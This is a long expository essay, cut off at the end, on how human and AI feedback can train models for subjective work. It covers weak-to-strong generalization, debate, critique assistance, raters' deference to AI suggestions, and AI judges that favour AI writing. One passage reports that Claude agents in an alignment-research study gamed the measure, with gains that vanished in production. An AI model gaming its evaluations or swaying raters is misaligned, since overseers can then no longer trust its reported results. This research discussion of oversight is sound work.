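The expert model wrote its critique first and was instructed to base its score on it. A human editor may decide that a story is dull and only then look for reasons. If those reasons don't match the real cause of the verdict, a proxy that learns from them will learn the wrong thing. The expert model's taste was also partly written down in its prompt, which included instructions to value coherence and dislike clichés. The proxy was another language model, and its scores agreed with the expert's to some extent before it received any feedback. A human editor's tacit criteria could be much harder to pass on.

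People also get tired and disagree with one another. A single AI model wrote all the critiques for each task, so although its scores varied a little, there were no disagreements between critics with different tastes. A pool of 100 editors would write critiques that contradict each other, and nobody knows how that would affect a proxy.

Writing a critique takes longer than giving a score, so asking for critiques would reduce the hours needed by less than it reduces the number of judgements. If a score alone takes ten minutes and a score with a critique takes 20, then collecting one-twentieth as many judgements would take one-tenth as many hours.

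No human readers judged whether the stories got better. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the 39-point gain, and a method that recovers 100% of it does as well by that model's judgement as direct training did. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, and they report considerable variation between identical runs.

Gathering enough expert critiques looks feasible, at least for stories. A batch of 1,500 critiques would take 500 hours, so 100 editors could finish it in five hours each. They would then have nothing to do until the next batch. Many of the contractors Dzieza interviewed already work in sudden bursts with long gaps between them, and they hate it. Paying editors to be on call would cost more, but it might keep the good ones.

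### Which limits can companies lift?

Companies could solve much of the problem for short, common kinds of work by spending more on each judgement. An extra 20 minutes for rereading, for example, costs about $17 at the median rate. They could also pay for repeated judgements and for people who are too busy to work for $50 an hour.

Small fields have too few specialists, and more can't be trained in time for the next model, even if the pay is higher. Richer feedback should help most in these fields. If a tenfold saving held for human reviewers, the 200 specialists in the earlier example could do in two years what would otherwise take them 20. Better sampling might save more of their time, though Ye and Benton's results give little reason to count on it.

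Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge will grow as models become more capable. Foody has an obvious interest in this being true, but the workers' experience with stumpers also suggests it. As a model improves, experts take longer to find something it does badly, so each useful correction costs more. The savings from better training methods have to grow faster than this cost.

Spending more money or collecting richer feedback doesn't change what the experts believe. When editors' tastes differ, their critiques will show what they disagree about, which votes alone would not, but someone still has to choose which taste the model should learn. If every expert misses the same weakness, a method that learns more from each critique will teach the model to miss it sooner.

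## Can a model judge better than the experts who taught it?

A reward model can judge better than any one of the experts whose choices it learned from, because it can learn what they agree on without copying their individual mistakes. It will usually copy a mistake that most of them make. A strong model might correct some of these shared mistakes using what it already knows, but the evidence for this is weakest for tasks with no answer key.

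### How individual mistakes cancel out

Suppose a company collects votes on 50,000 pairs of stories, with one editor voting on each pair. One editor can't stand the present tense, and another was tired that afternoon. The reward model's training data doesn't show who cast each vote, so the model can't learn what influenced each editor, and over thousands of pairs these influences mostly cancel out. A preference that most editors share, such as liking an ending that follows from the plot, consistently shifts the scores in the same direction.

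If each editor picks the story with the better ending 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the reward model can learn to pick it nearly every time. When tested against the editors' own votes, it would still match only about 70% of them.

Developers can improve a reward model by training it on where raters agree. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four ratings of each pair and treated agreement among raters as a sign of a strong preference. This raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3 points, and the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' response times did not help.

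### When the experts share a mistake

Suppose lawyers compare pairs of legal memos. In 80 of every 100 pairs, one memo is better in a familiar way, and each lawyer picks it 75% of the time. In the other 20, the better memo makes an early concession that lawyers tend to mistake for a blunder, as in the earlier example, so each lawyer picks the better memo only 40% of the time.

A reward model that learns the majority's preferences will get all of the 80 right and all of the 20 wrong.

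| Judge | Picks the better memo | Matches a lawyer's vote |
|---|---|---|
| A typical lawyer | 68% | 60% |
| Reward model that learned the majority's preferences | 80% | 72% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 68% |

The reward model judges memos better than the lawyers do overall, but it is worse than any of them on memos with a concession. The perfect judge predicts the lawyers' votes less accurately than the reward model does, so a developer who chose between the two on that test would keep the reward model, even though it is the worse judge.

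More votes from the same lawyers wouldn't fix this, but the reward model itself might. It usually starts as a copy of a language model trained on far more writing about advocacy than any lawyer has read. If it already represents the fact that courts trust a candid memo, training on the lawyers' votes might get it to apply what it has learned about good memos instead of copying the lawyers' judgments and mistakes.

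### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with small models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. To find out how well the strong model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels, which they called the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

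PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student) |
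| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student | Going through several models of increasing size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels (10–20 points more) |

Student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, even though they were trained only to copy them. But results were poor on preference data, the kind that matters most for subjective work. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. Language models may represent whether a film review is positive more clearly than they represent which answer OpenAI's raters preferred.

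The "correct" labels for the preference task were the raters' own choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would only have matched a model trained directly on those choices. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model can judge subjective work better than people do.

On the preference task, students with much weaker teachers improved at first, then got worse before they had gone through the training data once, because they were starting to copy their teachers' errors. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. However, Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn from human writing and get very good at predicting what people will say.

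Experts may also judge simple work well and complicated work badly. In a related chess experiment, models trained on correct answers to easy puzzles got better overall but did no better on hard puzzles than they had without training.

### Work on preferences since 2023

These experiments used the GPT-4 family, which is long out of date. Later work has mostly tried to explain or improve the results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes.

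The most relevant new result is discouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion, then tested these students on preference datasets with different prompts and raters. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the kind of data it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another dataset. Another student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and the performance ceiling on familiar data, presumably because the teacher was already close to that ceiling, and its transfer to a different dataset was slightly negative.

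Le and colleagues had some success with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original model. Their method came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data. Failures like this are hard to interpret because raters for different datasets may want different things. For example, a student that has learned one publisher's house style well will look like a poor judge at another.

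Other researchers have trained models without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels the examples itself, searching for labels that are consistent with one another, and then trains on them. On three tasks, including comparing answers to everyday requests, this matched training on the correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used the same method to train a reward model for moral judgements. It was right 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels.

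So crowdworkers' labels can be less useful than what a model has already learned, and careless ratings may not be worth paying for. But consistent labels can still be wrong. A model that always chose the more ornate story would label consistently, but it would be wrong whenever the plainer story was better.

The best reported score for weak-to-strong training on chat data comes from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small models in seven days. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had access to an evaluation server, and that the gains later vanished in production. Anthropic adds that the agents gamed the measure in ways it hadn't expected, and is optimistic only about problems whose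 outcomes can be graded. An evaluation server like the one the agents used requires an answer key.

### Does agreement between AI judges mean they are right?

AI judges often agree with each other much more than people do, but a study of astronomy questions shows why this doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether research questions generated from older papers had mattered to later science. Raters read each question with abstracts of later papers and decided whether the field had answered it, made some progress on it, asked it independently without resolving it, or ignored it. Five AI models, a professional annotation team and Mao, who is not an expert, all labelled the same 90 questions.

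| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Mao and the professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Mao and each of the two frontier models | 0.02 |
| The two frontier models (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.60 |

The agreement figures don't fit the idea that the two frontier models are simply more accurate. If every question had one right label and all the raters' mistakes were independent, the agreement between two raters would be roughly the product of their accuracy scores, where a score measures how closely a rater tracks the right label. The two models agree with each other at 0.60, so if they are equally good, each scores about 0.77. The professional team agrees with the models at 0.21, so it scores about 0.27 (0.21/0.77). The team agrees with Mao at 0.17, so Mao scores about 0.63 (0.17/0.27). Mao should then agree with the models at about 0.49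 (0.63 × 0.77), but the actual figure is 0.02.

Kappa only roughly follows this rule, and with 90 questions the agreement between the humans could be mostly luck. If we take the numbers at face value, though, the two models share something other than accuracy.

Models may agree with each other because they share a habit of reading the labels in a certain way. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, GPT-4.1's agreement with its earlier labels was only 0.57. It never used the code for a question that researchers had asked but not resolved. The names evidently carried some meaning that the definitions didn't, and models trained on similar text could easily share it. Two older models agreed with each other even more closely, at 0.71, largely because both hardly used two of the four labels.

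The models did use the papers when labelling. When Mao gave GPT-4.1 papers from a different question, it labelled the question as one that later research had engaged with in 20% of cases, compared with 74% for the right papers. Mao attributes the disagreement mostly to the labels, which were too open to interpretation for careful readers to agree, and warns that agreement between models would have overstated their reliability about threefold.

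This matters for training because some developers use agreement between AI judges to create extra data. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters, then added pairs on which several AI models all picked the same winner, whichever continuation came first. That filter removes a model's random errors but keeps any bias the models share, such as a preference for prose like their own. The models' preferences may also differ noticeably from the screenwriters'. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the screenwriters' choice in both orders for only about 1,400 of the original pairs, or roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

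### Faults that a model can neither fix nor see

An AI judge may also miss the same things as the model it is judging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to 500 hard requests, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had an AI model plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect. Other models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user's comment about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%.

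The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini picked the right revision 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix by itself, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. Some errors are harder for everyone, which probably explains part of the difference, and 72.2% is still far better than the 50% expected from guessing.

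Judging was much worse on complaints from real conversations. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision that dealt with the user's complaint in only 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 54% when Qwen had. The judge could declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the worse revision in the remaining cases. These figures are also less reliable because an AI model decided which revisions had dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa of 0.24).

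Don-Yehiya and colleagues left creative writing out of their main results because many of the planted errors there did no harm. When people checked a sample, only 59% of the changes had made the answer worse. Swapping a name, which would usually break a program, often does little damage to a story.

If the pattern also holds for subjective work, an AI judge will be least reliable on the faults that the writing model most needs someone else to point out. A nurse who reads a hospital scene and says that no ward works like that is supplying knowledge neither model has. Experts may therefore remain useful for what they know even after models match their taste.

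### A small model that taught itself to write better stories

A judge can be useful without being better than an expert. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B learned to write better stories with a frozen copy of itself as the only judge. The researchers wrote the 13 judging criteria by hand, but no person rated any stories during training.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training began with a single criterion, whether the story followed the prompt, and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counted for half the reward. In a trial that used only one criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then fell.

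Motwani and colleagues explain with a short formula why a mediocre judge can help. If the model writes two stories and keeps the one the judge prefers, the expected gain in quality is

gain = D × (q − 0.5)

where D is the average difference in quality between two of the model's stories and q is the chance that the judge picks the better one, with more weight on pairs that differ a lot. If two stories typically differ by 10 points and the judge is right 60% of the time, choosing gains one point. Training can build on that small gain over and over. It stops when the stories all become equally good or bad (D = 0) or the judge can no longer tell them apart (q = 0.5), and it goes into reverse if the judge starts to prefer the worse ones.

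Three professionals with experience of creative writing compared 500 pairs of stories, one written by the model before training and one after, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. Agreement among the three was moderate (kappa 0.548), in line with earlier studies of creative writing, and they were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs. The trained model also repeated phrases less often than it had before training, whereas a model trained with a fixed rubric repeated them more.

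In a separate test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model. It won 69.6% when stories were compared in pairs but criteria weren't added gradually, and only 55.7% when criteria were added gradually but stories weren't compared in pairs. Most of the benefit in fiction therefore seems to come from asking which story is better rather than asking for a score. The method also helped larger models more, up to the largest one tested, which had 14 billion parameters.

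This is good evidence that a model can improve at fiction without new expert ratings. It is much weaker evidence that a model can surpass experts, because a 4-billion-parameter model is a weak writer and its faults are probably easy to spot. The human readers compared its stories only with its own earlier ones, so we don't know how they compare with stories by an expert or by a model trained on expert ratings. A frontier model's best stories may differ in ways that a copy of the model can't rank, in which case q would be close to 0.5.

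### How could a judge prove itself against its teachers?

Li and colleagues report that their trained judge agreed with the screenwriters on 68% of 500 new pairs. This agreement rate would be the same whether the judge or the screenwriters were wrong on the other 32%. As the memo example showed, a better judge can even have a lower agreement rate.

One way around this is to train the judge on quick verdicts and test it on slow ones. Suppose lawyers who study the memos for a day, or argue them before a retired judge, pick the better one 90% of the time, whether or not there is a concession. A perfect judge would match 90% of these verdicts. The reward model trained on the hurried majority's preferences would match only 74%, because it would nearly always be wrong about the concessions. The perfect judge would therefore score higher than the reward model, whereas it scored lower when both were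 tested on the hurried votes.

Slow verdicts take a lot of time, so it makes sense to collect most of them on pairs where the judge disagrees with the majority of quick verdicts. The people giving slow verdicts shouldn't see the judge's verdict or its reasons, because a wrong argument can still convince them. Some people will also change their minds on a second look, regardless of the judge's verdict. Including a few pairs where a deliberately poor judge disagreed with the majority would show how often that happens.

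Companies could also test this with less skilled teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. For fiction, a company could train a judge model on first-year writing students' choices and test it against experienced editors' choices. If the model matched the editors' choices more often than the students did, it would have surpassed its teachers by the editors' standard. Success wouldn't prove that a model taught by editors could surpass them, but failure would make that much harder to believe.

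Stories with deliberately damaged endings could test a judge model as well as raters. The useful stories are those where most of the experts who taught the judge miss the damage. If the judge catches it anyway, it has detected something that their votes didn't teach it. But a judge could be very good at spotting damage and still be unable to tell which of two undamaged stories is better.

Research proposals and advice allow a more independent test, because later events can show that both the experts and the model were wrong. In August 2026, Mao fixed a set of 200 astronomy questions, generated by four methods, to check against papers published from 2027 to 2030. Experts and AI judges could rank questions like these now, and their rankings could later be compared with what was published. Mao concedes that this measures how much attention a question gets, which depends on fashion and on which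 telescopes get built. It would still provide evidence that doesn't come from the experts who taught the judge.

Fiction has no later event of this kind. If an AI judge rated a neglected story as a masterpiece, its taste might be better than its teachers' or just odd. The best evidence that it was better would be careful readers coming to the same view without seeing the judge's reasons, and still holding it a year later.

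## Can AI assistance help raters judge harder work?

A rater who can't tell which of two legal memos is better may still be able to check one claim about them, such as that a memo relies on a case that a higher court has overturned. Methods for assisting raters therefore have an AI model do the part that takes the most time or knowledge, such as finding the overturned case, and leave the rater a smaller judgement. The model can criticise the work, two models can argue about it, or raters can judge a long work in parts. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on tasks with right answers, so it is less clear how much they help with stories, advice or research proposals.

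Smaller judgements do seem to be easier. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice exam questions. Other participants each read two of these answers with their reasoning, criticised them and chose an answer. Another participant then read the two answers and two critiques of them, and gave a final answer. That person drew on the work of four others, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among five people who each worked alone.

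| Exam | One person's answer | Majority of five answers | Answer after judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| English | 49% | 56% | 61% |
| Chinese | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 78% | 80% |
| Civil service | 70% | 84% | 86% |

In every exam, polling five people would have given more than half of the improvement. Judging critiques did better than polling each time, but on the visual puzzles it was ahead by only one question out of 64.

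### Criticisms written by AI

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment on this question, run at OpenAI. People read a text and a summary of one aspect of it, then listed the summary's faults. Some of them also saw eight AI-written criticisms, which they could use, edit or ignore. A typical criticism in the project's data was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game.

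With this help, people found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78% of AI-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average score for these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

To test whether people had simply accepted false criticisms, the researchers asked some participants to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found 27% of these flaws without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the ones people found themselves.

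OpenAI later tried the method on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid programmers to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code and then rank critiques of it, and used the rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, rather than planted ones, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of experienced contractors 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone.

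The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem and a person checked it, the person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second rater working without the critic did so in 6%. This comparison may overstate the critic's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

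Critiques didn't significantly help contractors with difficult competition problems, where they had 20 minutes to pick the working program out of two and couldn't run either. The critic couldn't find the bugs. Similarly, a critic of fiction that can't recognize unconvincing dialogue presumably wouldn't help an editor who had missed it.

### Two models argue before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate a question in front of a human judge, with each defending a different answer. The models usually write their opening arguments at the same time, then read each other's and reply for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then picks an answer. Rewarding the winner during training encourages each model to expose the other's mistakes. The method works only if it is easier to expose a false argument than to make one convincing.

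Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges couldn't. The judges read up to 900 words of argument, and software marked which quotations came from the story.

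| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In tests, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. One reason may be that nobody challenges an adviser's choice of evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many of the judges' mistakes came from human advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

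Debate probably succeeded here largely because the judge couldn't read the story and the debaters could quote passages from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

A more recent trial with people did find that debate helped without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but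 the judges still finished less than eight points above guessing. A weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

Two models could also debate which of two stories is better. Since the rater can already read both stories, the debaters can only point out things the rater overlooked or try to change the rater's opinion of the stories. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debates on subjective questions, but only with an AI judge, and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role.

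AI assistance may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight methods, including debate, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

### Judging a long work in parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) is the classic experiment on splitting up a task. A model summarises short sections of a book, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the whole book. At each step, a person only has to compare a summary with the text it summarises.

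Suppose a novel has 30 chapters of 3,000 words. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute takes six hours. Checking one chapter's summary takes about 12 minutes, and 30 people can each check one chapter at the same time. If each summary is 150 words long, one more person can read all 30 in 18 minutes and check the summary of the book against them.

But even a small chance of error adds up over many checks. If each of the 31 checks has a 5% chance of letting a mistake through, the chance that at least one mistake gets through is about 80% (1 − 0.95³¹).

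Splitting answers into smaller parts suits factual accuracy best. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had people check single sentences from AI answers because reliable labels were easier to get for sentences than for whole answers. The study's AI assistant split each sentence further into separate claims.

Reviewing a research proposal also splits fairly well into separate questions. One specialist can check whether anyone has already done the experiment, and another whether the sample is large enough. But some of the questions are just as hard to answer separately. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, list ten common criteria for reviewing research papers. They think reviewers can settle only one fairly reliably from the paper itself, which is whether it reports everything it should.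 They think reviewers can partly assess the soundness of the methods, but can't reliably judge novelty or importance at the time of the review.

Judging a work chapter by chapter from summaries is least suited to fiction, because a novel can be dull even if every chapter is good. An image in chapter 2 may matter only because it returns in chapter 28, and a summary of chapter 2 will probably leave it out. An assistant could show the rater both passages and ask whether the repetition works, but only if it detects the connection between them.

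### One story and two comments

Suppose a rater is judging a story about Ines, who goes to her late brother's flat to sell his piano. On the first page she finds the lid locked and the key missing. In the last scene she lifts the lid and plays a note, and the story ends, "It was still in tune." An AI critic makes two comments:

- The lid is locked on the first page, and nobody unlocks it before Ines plays.
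- The last line is deeply moving.

The rater can check the comment about the lid in a couple of minutes by finding both scenes and skimming the pages between them. If the critic overlooked a sentence in which Ines finds the key, the rater will see it. Every rater who looks will find the same facts, but deciding how much the mistake matters still takes judgement, and one reader might think that Ines only imagines the note.

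No passage in the story could show that the praise is wrong. The rater rereads the last line expecting to be moved, and may well be. They probably can't tell whether they noticed something they had rushed past or the critic talked them into it. Persuasion isn't always bad, since good editors and teachers also change how people read.

A company could test for this by showing half the raters a critique that praises this story's last line, and the other half an equally fluent critique that praises the competing story's last line. If each half favours whichever story the critic praised, the praise is swaying them regardless of the writing. An invented plot hole should sway far fewer raters, as long as they check the story for it.

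The critic could also make its praise easier to check. It might point out that the brother tuned pianos for a living, and that the last line mentions the tuning but not him. The rater can confirm both facts, then decide whether the line is moving.

Studies of human agreement mostly fit this distinction. In research collected by Spangher and colleagues, agreement was 0.68 among people checking factual claims, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 among people labelling the emotion in sentences from tales. Some literary judgements are about as easy to agree on as facts, however, since agreement was above 0.7 among experts deciding whether a story had an unreliable narrator. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors reviewing critiques of code also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities.

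### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues tested how much of an AI assistant's work raters should see. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, while raters without help were right 69.3% of the time.

Raters who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, there was no significant gain. Showing raters AI arguments for two opposite verdicts removed both the harm and the benefit, possibly because raters ignored the arguments.

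Raters also got better with practice. In a later round, the quotations no longer helped, and raters were less accurate when shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when given no help. Experienced editors may therefore need less help than the online workers in these trials, or a different kind of help.

For a story, the equivalent would be a critic that quotes the two piano scenes without judging their quality. This is safer than praise, but the choice of passages can still influence the rater. For example, a critic could make a story seem worse by quoting only its weakest lines.

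### When raters adopt the assistant's opinion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes the large trial most similar to subjective rating, although it did not involve fiction or experts. The researchers recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, including some about decisions on COVID-19 vaccines. More than one label was often plausible. Five people labelled each excerpt, and some of them saw labels suggested by an AI model.

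Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% when they saw the suggestions. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the software highlighted those labels in advance. The workers weren't any faster with suggestions, though most groups felt more confident. One label, for people who based their decisions on data, became nearly five times as common.

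The suggestions may sometimes have been better than the workers' own ideas. But when the researchers scored GPT-4 against labels it had influenced, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although the model hadn't changed. A company that made this mistake with stories might conclude that its model had learned the raters' taste, when the model's suggestions had actually changed how the raters judged the stories.

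Shared assistance also makes a panel less useful. Suppose nine raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all follow an assistant that is right 75% of the time, each rater improves, but the majority verdict falls to 75% because all nine give the same answer. Any two raters would now agree on every comparison instead of 58% of them, so the ratings would seem to have improved on the usual agreement checks.

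Giving each rater a different AI assistant may help less than it seems. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores for research papers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Automated rewriting that changed only a paper's presentation could also raise its AI scores. If raters rely on an AI reviewer like these, training could teach a model to raise its scores through presentation alone.

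An AI assistant's preferences could matter a lot when raters judge research proposals. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human and AI reviewers scored human-written and AI-written proposals for eight projects. The AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposal higher in all eight, while the human panel scored the human-written one higher in five. The sample is small, but an assistant that favors AI-written proposals could gradually lead the raters it helps to favor them too.

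Experts may resist AI influence better than online workers. The AI conference AAAI supplied AI reviews alongside human ones for papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that most reviewers who answered a survey said the AI review hadn't changed their evaluation, though people don't always know what influenced them. Respondents also said the AI reviews raised points that people would struggle to catch but missed others that people would probably have caught. Attitudes toward AI matter too, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who liked AI more were less likely to correct its mistakes.

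### Keeping raters' judgement independent

One safeguard is to give raters arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could consult an AI model that answered three in four correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

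Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. When a rater compares two stories, opposing critics could at least stop the rater from hearing only praise for one of them. They won't help if both critics like the same ornate prose and argue only about which story has more of it.

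Companies can also record a rater's verdict both before and after the rater sees any help, as Recchia and colleagues did. The first verdict is independent of the assistant, and the difference between the two shows what the assistant changed. Committing to an answer first may also make people less likely to defer, according to earlier research described by Jain and colleagues. If a rater changes their verdict because of the locked piano, the company can check the reason and use the new verdict. If they change it because the critic called the last line moving, the first verdict is probably better evidence of their taste.

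Companies can plant flaws to test whether the help works, but they also need to plant false criticisms to see how often raters accept them. Suppose ten stories out of 100 have a plot hole, and a critic helps raters catch 45% of the holes instead of 27%, the same improvement as in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. The raters catch about two more holes, but if they also accept an invented hole in 5% of the other 90 stories, they wrongly mark down four or five stories.

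Assistance that helps raters find planted flaws may not help them find natural ones, since the bugs that contractors planted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe and harder for people to catch than ChatGPT's own. Tests with planted errors also can't show whether assistance changes raters' taste. To test that, a company could have assisted and unassisted raters compare the same pairs of error-free stories, then check whether the assisted raters' choices are closer to the assistant's own.

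## Can existing works and choices replace new ratings?

Nobel Prize winners are unlikely to rate AI stories for $50 an hour, but they have already written novels, and journal editors have spent decades choosing papers. Developers can use admired works as examples of good writing, or train on existing judgements such as prizes and journal acceptances.

Existing choices have some advantages over paid ratings. An editor's choice affects the editor's reputation, and choices made before chatbots existed can't have come from a chatbot. But nobody made these choices to teach a model, so they also reflect things other than quality.

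The simplest way to use admired works is to train a model to imitate them. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, fine-tuning on authors' complete books was enough to make trained readers favor the model's writing. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score new text, and a team at Meta has tried to derive such a score from the admired works.

### AI judges that prefer AI writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) first checked whether ordinary AI judges could provide the score. They removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from each of a set of computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote replacements of similar length, then judged whether the replacement or the published original was better. The models preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With ordinary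 AI-written rubrics, the replacement scored higher every time.

The rubrics were part of the problem because they listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A replacement that crammed in details from the whole paper therefore scored well, while an author who had deliberately left details for a later section lost points.

This test assumes that the published sections were better, but the researchers didn't ask readers whether they agreed. Other studies collected human opinions and also found that AI judges favoured AI writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for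 originality, which was far from what human readers thought.

### Learning a rubric that favours the expert

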